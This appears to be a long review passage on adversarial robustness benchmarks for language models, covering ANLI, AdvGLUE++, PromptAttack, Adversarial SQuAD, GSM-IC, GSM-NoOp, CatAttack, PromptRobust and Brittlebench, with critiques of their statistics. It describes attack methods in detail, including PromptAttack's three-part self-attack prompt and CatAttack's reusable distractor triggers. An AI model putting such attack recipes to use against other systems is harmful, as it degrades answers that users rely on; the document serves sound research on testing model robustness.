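The team ran three rounds. After each one, they trained a stronger model on the new examples and had the writers try to fool it. The model's confirmed errors made up 18.3% of the examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. Across the three rounds, a confirmed example took nearly five minutes on average. RoBERTa, trained on the data from all three, scored 73.8% on the first round's test items and 44.4% on the third's.

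Examples written by people still needed checking. Over the three rounds, the models' predictions differed from the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, and the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors.

Unlike AdvGLUE's sentences, ANLI's statements are new and have no unaltered originals for comparison, so a wrong answer shows that the model could not handle the inference, but not that a small rewording changed its answer. But ANLI's writers could use idioms, implied facts and numbers in ways that no word-swapping program would find.

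### Chat models in 2023

AdvGLUE appeared a year before ChatGPT. In February 2023, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues) tested ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE's five tasks without any task-specific training. The AdvGLUE team keeps its test set hidden, so Wang, Hu and colleagues used the public development set, which has only 576 items, and added 1,200 items from ANLI's third round.

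ChatGPT had the lowest failure rate of the ten models on all of these sets: 39.9% on SST-2, 18.0% on QQP, 32.2% on MNLI, 34.5% on QNLI, 24.7% on RTE and 55.3% on ANLI. Wang, Hu and colleagues call these attack success rates and define them relative to the originals a model gets right. However, the numbers match plain error rates over all the altered items, such as 14 errors in 78 on QQP, and the definition cannot apply to ANLI, which has no originals. Without scores on the unaltered sentences, readers cannot tell how many of ChatGPT's errors the perturbations caused.

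*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison a few months later, using the hidden test set. GPT-4 scored 87.6% on the original sentences and 78.2% on the altered ones, while GPT-3.5 went from 79.1% to 67.4%. The best model on the public AdvGLUE leaderboard scored higher than GPT-4 on the original sentences, at 92.7%, but much lower on the altered ones, at 65.8%.

Some of this large apparent gain in robustness is probably real, but the AdvGLUE texts were selected because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, and a model built and trained differently will not share all of their weaknesses. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore ran five word-level attacks on three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, and tested the two GPT models on the resulting texts, which they called AdvGLUE++. GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 63.3%, and GPT-3.5's to between 49.2%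 and 59.7%, depending on which open model the attack had targeted.

AdvGLUE++ did not go through the filters that made AdvGLUE credible. One item changes "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" to "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green." Another changes "Euro-Disney is a theme park outside Paris" to "euro-disney is a theme mungo outside genus." A model may well be right to change its answer on such texts. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) published these examples in *An LLM can Fool Itself* as some of the worst. When they applied AdvGLUE's limit of 15% changed words to AdvGLUE++, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 39.2% to 6.6%.

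That limit must also have removed some valid attacks, since changing two words in a short sentence can exceed it. Still, about five in six of the apparent successes relied on larger changes than AdvGLUE would have allowed, so the low GPT-4 scores on AdvGLUE++ are weak evidence of real errors.

### PromptAttack: the model writes its own test

Xu and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to produce texts for a particular model, which is to ask the model itself. Their method, PromptAttack, needs no confidence scores and no search through thousands of candidates. The prompt has three parts:

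1. The original input gives the sentence and its correct label.
2. The attack objective tells the model to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning but that should receive a different label.
3. The attack guidance gives one instruction for changing the sentence and tells the model to return only the result.

PromptAttack has nine possible instructions. Three are for changing characters, by misspelling up to two words, changing up to two letters, or adding up to two characters at the end of the sentence. Three are for changing words, by swapping up to two for synonyms, deleting up to two unimportant ones, or adding up to two neutral ones. The other three are for adding a meaningless user name, paraphrasing the sentence, or changing its grammatical structure.

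In one example, GPT-3.5 rewrote the review "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did." as "the iditarod lasts for days - this just simply felt like it did." When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to classify the new version, it changed its label from negative to positive. The Iditarod is a long sled-dog race, and adding "simply" doesn't change the joke, so the new label is a real error.

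A filter then decides whether to use the new sentence x' or go back to the original x:

use x' if h_word(x, x') ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT(x, x') ≥ τ₂; otherwise use x

Here h_word is the share of words changed. Its limit, τ₁, is 15% for character and word changes, but sentence-level changes have no such limit. The second measure, BERTScore, pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using vectors from RoBERTa to measure similarity. It averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages, p and q, as 2pq/(p + q). Xu and colleagues set τ₂ for each task to the average BERTScore of the AdvGLUE texts, which is between 0.92 and 0.94.

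In the main experiments, the model applies all nine instructions to each input. The attack succeeds if any of the nine results passes the filter and changes a previously correct answer. A second version also gives the model five examples of each kind of change.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, with examples | AdvGLUE texts on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 75.2% | 33.0% |
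| QQP | 23.8% | 48.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| MNLI, matched | 63.1% | 69.9% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 25.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 70.8% | 72.1% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 34.8% |
| RTE | 34.8% | 39.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 23.1% |
| QNLI | 45.6% | 78.4% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 22.0% |
| Average | 50.8% | 63.2% | 42.5% | 48.3% | 25.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that PromptAttack is much stronger than AdvGLUE, but the comparison gives PromptAttack nine attempts per input and AdvGLUE one. Without examples in the prompt, no single instruction succeeded on more than 14.6% of GPT-3.5's inputs on average, and the synonym instruction succeeded on only 3.2%.

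Some of the averages also combine very different results from different prompts. On QNLI, PromptAttack's average success rate against Llama 2 7B was 45.6%, but the rate was about 5% to 7% when the classification prompt contained no solved examples and 83% to 88% when it contained some. Xu and colleagues suspect that the solved examples confused the smaller model.

### Does the new sentence deserve the old label?

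The two demands in the attack objective conflict, since the easiest way to get a different label is to write a sentence for which that label is correct. Xu and colleagues relied on the filter to prevent this and did not have anyone read the resulting sentences.

PromptAttack's own examples suggest that its filter is not enough. A negative review calls the film *Chelsea Walls* "a triple-espresso endurance challenge". In the altered version, the film "presents an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge", and GPT-3.5 labels it positive. Many readers would hesitate to say whether the new sentence is still negative. BERTScore is poorly suited to catching such cases, because a single added word barely changes the average when nearly all the other words have a close match.

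The results on other models suggest the same thing. Xu and colleagues took the SST-2 sentences that GPT-3.5 had written against itself and tested them on BERT, RoBERTa and both Llama 2 models. The success rate was 78% on BERT, 75% on RoBERTa and between 87% and 90% on the Llama 2 models, compared with 75% on GPT-3.5. The models may share a weakness, but high rates on all of them would also be expected if many of the sentences had really changed from negative to positive or the reverse. There is less reason to suspect this on MNLI, where the rates on BERT and RoBERTa were only about half the rate on GPT-3.5.

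The result of a self-attack depends on how well the model writes as well as on how well it classifies. When Llama 2 7B received examples of each change, it copied their format and returned the old and new sentences joined by an arrow. The filter rejected many of these, and the average success rate fell from 50.8% to 40.1% even though the model had not become more robust. A tester can avoid this by having a different model write the changes, as Hyun, Guo and Babar did in METAL.

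### What happens to a fixed set as it ages

Researchers still use AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both among its adversarial benchmarks, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to measure how much accuracy compressed models lose. But scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the 2023 figures are for systems that their developers have since replaced. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes evaluations such as *DecodingTrust* as snapshots in time.

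New scores would also be harder to interpret, because models may have trained on the tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes task contamination, where a model has seen many training examples of the same kind of task, from test contamination, where it has seen the test items themselves or near-copies. ANLI and AdvGLUE++ are public. AdvGLUE's main test set is hidden, but its automatic attacks started from GLUE sentences that have been online with their labels since 2018. Since a valid perturbation leaves the label unchanged, a model that has memorised the original sentence's label can repeat it for the altered sentence and appear robust even if it misinterprets the change.

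Contamination can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on clean data and another on clean data plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The second copy scored an average of 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks. Contamination may also be getting worse. On a set of tax-law questions, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found more signs of it in newer frontier models than in earlier ones, with about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for GPT-4.1. These experiments did not use AdvGLUE, and it is unknown how much contamination has affected AdvGLUE scores. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) notes that when scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, it is usually unclear whether ability or contamination is responsible.

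Contamination mostly raises scores, so failing an old, human-checked item is still good evidence of a weakness, but passing one is not good evidence of robustness. Failures are less reliable evidence when the sentences come from an unchecked generator such as PromptAttack. Its sentences are new, so memorised answers are less of a concern, but an apparent error may be a correct response to a sentence whose meaning has changed. Having people label the successful attacks, as the AdvGLUE team did with its candidates, would show how far to trust the attack success rate, even if they labelled only a random sample.

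### Newer ways to alter a benchmark

Recent work mostly creates new variants of the test sentences and compares each model's scores on the originals and the variants. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) tests 17 models on paraphrases of four GLUE tasks, and reports a robustness ratio so that a small model with modest accuracy can still rate well for stability. In *aiXamine* (2025), larger models generally did better on clean prompts, but much of their advantage disappeared on adversarial ones.

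In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to make one chosen model fail while its competitors kept their scores. They altered 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and ran them on three open models of similar size. Ordinary attacks lowered all three models' scores about equally, with differences that rarely exceeded five percentage points. The researchers then changed the search to accept an alteration only if the target model answered wrongly and the others answered correctly. They also had a separate language model write paraphrases and trained it on the ones that best met this goal. They found that selective attacks exist and can change how models rank.

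This rule is nearly the reverse of AdvGLUE's first filter, which kept a text only if all three models failed on it. It offers some protection against changes that alter the correct answer, because those would probably mislead the other models too. But the resulting questions can't be used to rank models fairly, since the researchers chose them to make one particular model look worse.

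## Distracting sentences in reading passages and arithmetic problems

Swapping or rewriting words changes the text that determines the answer, so someone has to check whether the old label still fits. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoided much of this problem by leaving the original text intact and adding a sentence to the end. The original passages came from SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The altered version is known as Adversarial SQuAD.

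In one example from Jia and Liang, a paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added to the paragraph, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A model called BiDAF answered John Elway before the sentence was added and Jeff Dean afterward. The added sentence shares several words with the question but is about a different man, number and game.

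Adversarial SQuAD exposes models that overlook a difference that matters, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability. TextFooler exposes the opposite weakness, in which a model reacts to a change that shouldn't matter.

### How the program builds the sentence

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. It changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites from WordNet, and names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in a word embedding. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
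2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the true one from a list covering 26 types. In this case it picks "Central Park".
3. It applies about 50 hand-written rules to turn the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

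AddSent then tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved version at random without querying the model. Another variant, AddAny, searches for a ten-word string of gibberish, which requires access to the model's probabilities.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 16 published models, AddSent lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. AddOneSent, which uses no search, lowered it to 46.6, about three-quarters of the drop that AddSent caused. AddAny lowered the average score of four models to 6.7.

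People did much better than the models. Crowd workers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The AddSent figure understates how well people did, because it takes the worst result from up to five groups of readers, and at least one group will often make mistakes for unrelated reasons. When the four main models failed on AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of BiDAF's failures and found only one added sentence that a reader could take as answering the question.

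Training on such sentences raised BiDAF's score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and the kinds of false answers it had seen in training.

### Irrelevant facts in school arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the idea to models that write out solutions. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, choosing only ones that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They then inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each.

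The sentences come from templates such as "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]." Shi and colleagues varied three things: whether the sentence fits the topic of the problem, whether it names someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number is within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution. The benchmark, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and they used a random sample of 4,000.

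In one problem, a language model must calculate how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The model correctly answered $48, the price of six bars. Shi and colleagues then added that Maria's neighbor buys new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. This doesn't change the answer, but the model calculated $8 × 12 = $96, as if a bar lasted one month. With a different prompt, it used the neighbor's 10 months as the interval for Maria's soap and got $960. The first error is more surprising because the model didn't use the irrelevant number.

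These are the results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family:

| Prompting method | Original problems | With an added sentence | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example solved in steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6.0% |
| Splitting the problem into smaller questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18.0% |
| Writing a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |

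The last two columns correspond to counting failures by run and by input. Each original problem had about 40 versions on average, so the last column is a severe test.

Distracting sentences lowered accuracy the most when they were on the topic of the problem. With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy was 63.1% with these sentences and 80.7% with sentences on other topics. Names connected to the problem also lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 68.3%, while the size of the number in the distracting sentence changed accuracy by only about four points.

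Shi and colleagues tried several remedies. With one solved example in the prompt, telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Putting an irrelevant sentence in the solved example raised it to 76.8%, and doing both raised it to 78.1%. Generating 20 solutions and taking the most common answer helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. Combining this with splitting the problem into smaller questions raised accuracy to 93.4%, but the model still solved every version of only 45% of the problems.

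### GSM-Symbolic and the smaller kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Its GSM-NoOp test added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

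| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The o1 models were early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They did better than most others but still lost 15 to 29 percentage points.

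Solved examples helped less than they had in GSM-IC. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. The main models' scores stayed within their normal variation, though some weaker models improved a lot. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) later tested Llama 2 models with irrelevant numbers in the solved examples and also found mixed results. On the harder problems, only the smallest model clearly got worse. Whether this remedy works therefore seems to depend on the model and the problem.

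Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not truly reason. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that several of the paper's findings were not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this is true under their critics' assumptions. The dispute is mainly about the small differences between GSM8K and the versions with new names and numbers. The drops on GSM-NoOp are much larger, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 32 points.

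### CatAttack: one sentence for every problem

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp tailor each distracting sentence to its problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that could be added to any maths problem. In their system, CatAttack, GPT-4o adds text to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tries to solve it, and another model compares the result with the known answer. GPT-4o then revises the text, for up to 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3 stands in for the target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which is slower and more expensive to query.

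CatAttack found alterations that made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved, or 35%. Of these, 114 also made R1 fail. The researchers read the altered problems and found that only 60% kept their original meaning, although GPT-4o had instructions not to change a word of the question. R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. If both percentages apply to all 114 problems, about 55 were real errors.

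From these, Rajeev and colleagues extracted three reusable triggers:

- A general statement: "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- A piece of trivia: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- A misleading question: "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They added each trigger to 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The higher rates combine all three triggers, so a problem counts as a failure if any one of them leads to a wrong answer. R1's 4.5% is only about ten problems.

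If the results table lists the triggers in the order the paper introduces them, the cat sentence that gave the paper its title left R1's error rate unchanged and multiplied the smaller model's by only 1.24. According to the abstract, however, the sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The misleading question doubled R1's error rate, but it hints at a wrong answer, so it tests whether a model adopts a suggested answer more than whether it can ignore irrelevant facts.

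The triggers also made some answers much longer. This table gives the share of altered problems for which the answer exceeded a given multiple of its original length:

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

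On one geometry problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens (word pieces) and correctly answered 61. When the researchers added the question about 175, R1 used 16,420 tokens and answered 175. Users pay for every token, so longer answers cost them more. But a reasoning model's answers also vary in length when it gets the same problem twice, so part of the effect in the table may be ordinary variation. The paper does not report how often answers grow this much without a trigger.

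### Tests from 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy on this kind of test. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the loss. Models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was present.

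Akimitsu found no detectable difference in the loss between models with and without reasoning ability. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors in school maths problems lowered reasoning models' scores by 14.2 to 19.9 points and ordinary models' scores by up to 40.7, though the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens per problem. The results may differ because Akimitsu's economics problems are much harder, which gives a model that reasons at length more opportunities to go wrong.

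*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added whole documents and chat histories to 11 existing benchmarks. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, and to 48.0 with a passage that another model had written to resemble the question. The drop varied greatly between tasks. With the model-written passages, Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on a 2025 maths competition and from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents.

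The averages also make the fall look larger than it is on most tasks. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. It fell by 38%, while an ordinary average of the same 11 scores would fall by 29%. They also describe a filter to remove passages that might help the model. A separate risk is that a passage gives good reason to believe a different answer. This risk is greatest on tasks where the model has to rely on the documents it receives.

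### Why the correct answer stays fixed

AddSent picks replacement words from a word embedding, as TextFooler does. TextFooler's replacements must preserve the original meaning, which they often fail to do, while AddSent's must change it so that the new sentence does not answer the question. The original paragraph still supports the original answer, so the tester only has to make sure that the new sentence does not contradict that answer. This is usually easier than showing that two sentences mean the same thing.

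The design also suits models that generate text. A correct solution to an arithmetic problem must end in the right number, however the model words it. A program can extract the final number and compare it with the known answer, so the tester doesn't need a similarity score for the output. With ready-made sentences, the tester doesn't need the model's confidence scores either.

Jia and Liang tested robustness with Adversarial SQuAD by measuring how far accuracy falls under a perturbation, so Hyun and colleagues are unfair to describe it as one of several datasets that test only accuracy. They are partly right that it contains few cases because labels are expensive. The questions needed no new labels, but people had to correct and approve the added sentences. GSM-IC greatly reduced that work by using templates to generate 58,052 problems from 100.

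Hyun and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize the method's narrow coverage, because it needs a task with one checkable answer. If a tester adds a sentence about cats to a news article, a good summary may mention cats. If they add a sentence of praise to a negative review, the correct label may change. Lee and colleagues extended the method to tasks such as customer service with software tools, but only by using benchmarks that already had a way to score success.

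### When is an added fact irrelevant?

School problems rarely contain facts that the solver doesn't need, so a careful reader may assume that an added fact matters and try to use it. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39, which is the difference in cost between the items kept. The word "if" partly supports that reading.

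Other errors are harder to excuse. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that come to $291 at today's prices, and the added detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. The task is to find what he should pay now, but o1-preview calculated the total at last year's prices and answered $261.90.

An added fact can also make a problem odd without changing its answer. In one GSM-IC problem, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24. According to the added sentence, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, so he was 12 then and became a father at 14. A reader who works this out may suspect a misprint.

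Shi and colleagues argue that real problems usually come with extra information, and that a useful system has to work out what matters. They also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and adults. Since people who can reason also make such errors, the errors are weaker evidence that a model can't reason.

Their experiment with instructions is better evidence against the objection that the models merely assumed every fact in a problem matters. If that were the cause, telling the models they could ignore irrelevant facts should have prevented most of the errors. With one solved example in the prompt, the instruction recovered only 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost. The assumption may explain some of the errors, but probably not most of them, at least for that model.

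Researchers can also design problems that leave less room for dispute. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generate arithmetic problems from graphs of the reasoning steps, which lets them control where the distractors go. They still found that models were sensitive to irrelevant context. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) uses chains of logical rules and adds only rules that are logically unconnected to the chain the model must follow. These designs show whether a fact is logically needed, but not whether an ordinary reader would expect to use it.

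Testers can settle that by giving the altered problems to people, as Jia and Liang did. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on GSM-NoOp, so it is unclear how many people would also answer $39. Akimitsu's problems are available only on request. This prevents models from memorising them, but most readers can't check whether the added passages are really irrelevant.

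## PromptRobust and Brittlebench: rewording instructions and questions

The input to a chat model usually has two parts: an instruction, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative", and the text it applies to. A developer may reuse one instruction on thousands of texts, so an instruction that the model misinterprets can cause errors on all of them. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore altered only the instruction. They first called their benchmark PromptBench, which is now the name of a broader evaluation library (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

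### Attacking the instruction

Write P for the instruction, x for a text with the correct answer y, and f for the model. The attack looks for a change δ to the instruction that makes the total error over a whole dataset as large as possible:

max over δ of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y )

L measures the model's error on one text, and the type of attack limits which changes δ are allowed. TextFooler looks for a separate change for each text, but PromptRobust needs a single change that works on all of them. Testing each candidate therefore requires running the model on the entire dataset, and an attack needed about 100 such passes on average. To reduce computation, Zhu, Wang and colleagues used samples of 71 to 1,000 examples per dataset.

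They attacked instructions at four levels:

- **Characters:** misspellings from TextBugger and DeepWordBug.
- **Words:** substitutions from TextFooler and BERT-Attack.
- **Sentences:** an empty phrase from StressTest, repeated five times, or a random string of ten letters and digits from CheckList.
- **Meaning:** instructions that the researchers wrote in six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French, and translated into English to imitate how people from different countries might phrase a request.

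PromptRobust has 13 datasets for eight tasks: sentiment, grammar, duplicate sentences, entailment, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, translation and maths. It includes CoLA, the grammar task that AdvGLUE had to leave out. A typo in the instruction doesn't change the sentence being judged, so the label stays correct as long as the instruction keeps its meaning. In a small study, at least 85% of people found the altered instructions acceptable.

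Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured damage as a performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original)

The score is accuracy for classification, F1 for reading comprehension and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, for translation. These are the averages over models and datasets:

| Level | Attack | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | 21% |
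| Characters | DeepWordBug | 17% |
| Words | TextFooler | 31% |
| Words | BERT-Attack | 33% |
| Sentences | CheckList | 12% |
| Sentences | StressTest | 11% |
| Meaning | Translated instructions | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives the average drop for word-level attacks as 39%, but its results section gives 33%. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so the drop varied greatly between models, datasets and instructions. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

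Two choices make the drops look larger. First, the researchers wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three that scored best. An instruction that scored well partly by luck tends to score lower after any change. Second, the drop rate is relative to the original score, so a 20-point loss counts as a 25% drop for a model that started at 80% and a 50% drop for one that started at 40%.

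Vicuna, an open chat model, had the largest average drop, at 69%, followed by Llama 2 13B at 51% and ChatGPT at 18%. GPT-4's drop was only 8%. However, attacking GPT-4 directly was too expensive, so it was tested only on instructions that the search had found against ChatGPT. Such instructions transferred poorly to other models too, so the 8% is weak evidence that GPT-4 was robust.

Later studies found large effects without searching for failures. Sadrieh (2026) summarises two in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

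### How Brittlebench alters a question

*Brittlebench*, which Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in October, applies changes like these to existing benchmarks. It alters the question itself, in 15 ways that form four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** adding typos, deleting stop words, splitting words, merging words, adding spaces around punctuation, and inserting runs of spaces.
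- **Padding:** adding five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** adding a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing:** changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewording freely. GPT-4o writes these versions.

The default typo setting is heavy. Each word has a 50% chance of being selected, and each character in a selected word has a 50% chance of a typo.

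Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other two are GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, and HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving only if the question still contains the information needed to answer it. They checked the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words) most closely. GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions from six benchmarks and found five failures, so 99.8% passed. In one kind of failure, a split in "greater than" changed the logic of the question. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it.

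The 99.8% figure may be somewhat too high because the judges saw both versions. A garbled word is easier to recognise next to the original, and the model under test receives only the garbled version.

### Splitting the variance

A benchmark score combines two kinds of variation. Some questions are hard for a model however they are worded, while others switch between right and wrong as the wording changes. Brittlebench separates the two. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of its wording. Then:

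Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]

The first term is item difficulty, or how much the questions differ in their average score across versions. The second is prompt sensitivity, or how much the answers to a single question vary between versions, averaged over questions. Here is an invented example with four questions in four versions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within the question |
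|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.125. The variances within the questions average (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity therefore each account for half of the total variance, so the brittleness score, the share due to prompt sensitivity, is 50%.

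Every version in the table has an accuracy of 50%, so a tester who compared only averages would conclude that wording made no difference. In actual tests with the *perturber* library, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but left average accuracy almost unchanged.

Measured brittleness scores were about 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. The score is a share of total variance, so it doesn't show how often answers change. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 questions right in every version and gets the last one right in half of the versions. Its total variance is tiny, but its brittleness score is also about 50%.

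The score also depends on which changes the tester includes, since harsher ones raise the second term. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the second term includes any random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### How much accuracy the models lost

This table shows each model's clean accuracy, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and how many points the model lost under the most damaging change in each group. The prompts contained no solved examples.

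| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

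Word-level changes lowered every model's scores, and larger models were only slightly more robust. The most damaging change was runs of extra spaces for Claude Opus 4.5 and typos for GPT-5. The 95% intervals for these two drops, which reflect the choice of benchmarks, are 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5, too wide to show that GPT-5 is more fragile.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from putting quotation marks around the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score even more, by 27.3 points. Combining changes usually lowered scores further, and some pairs reduced the same model's accuracy on MMLU by about 45%.

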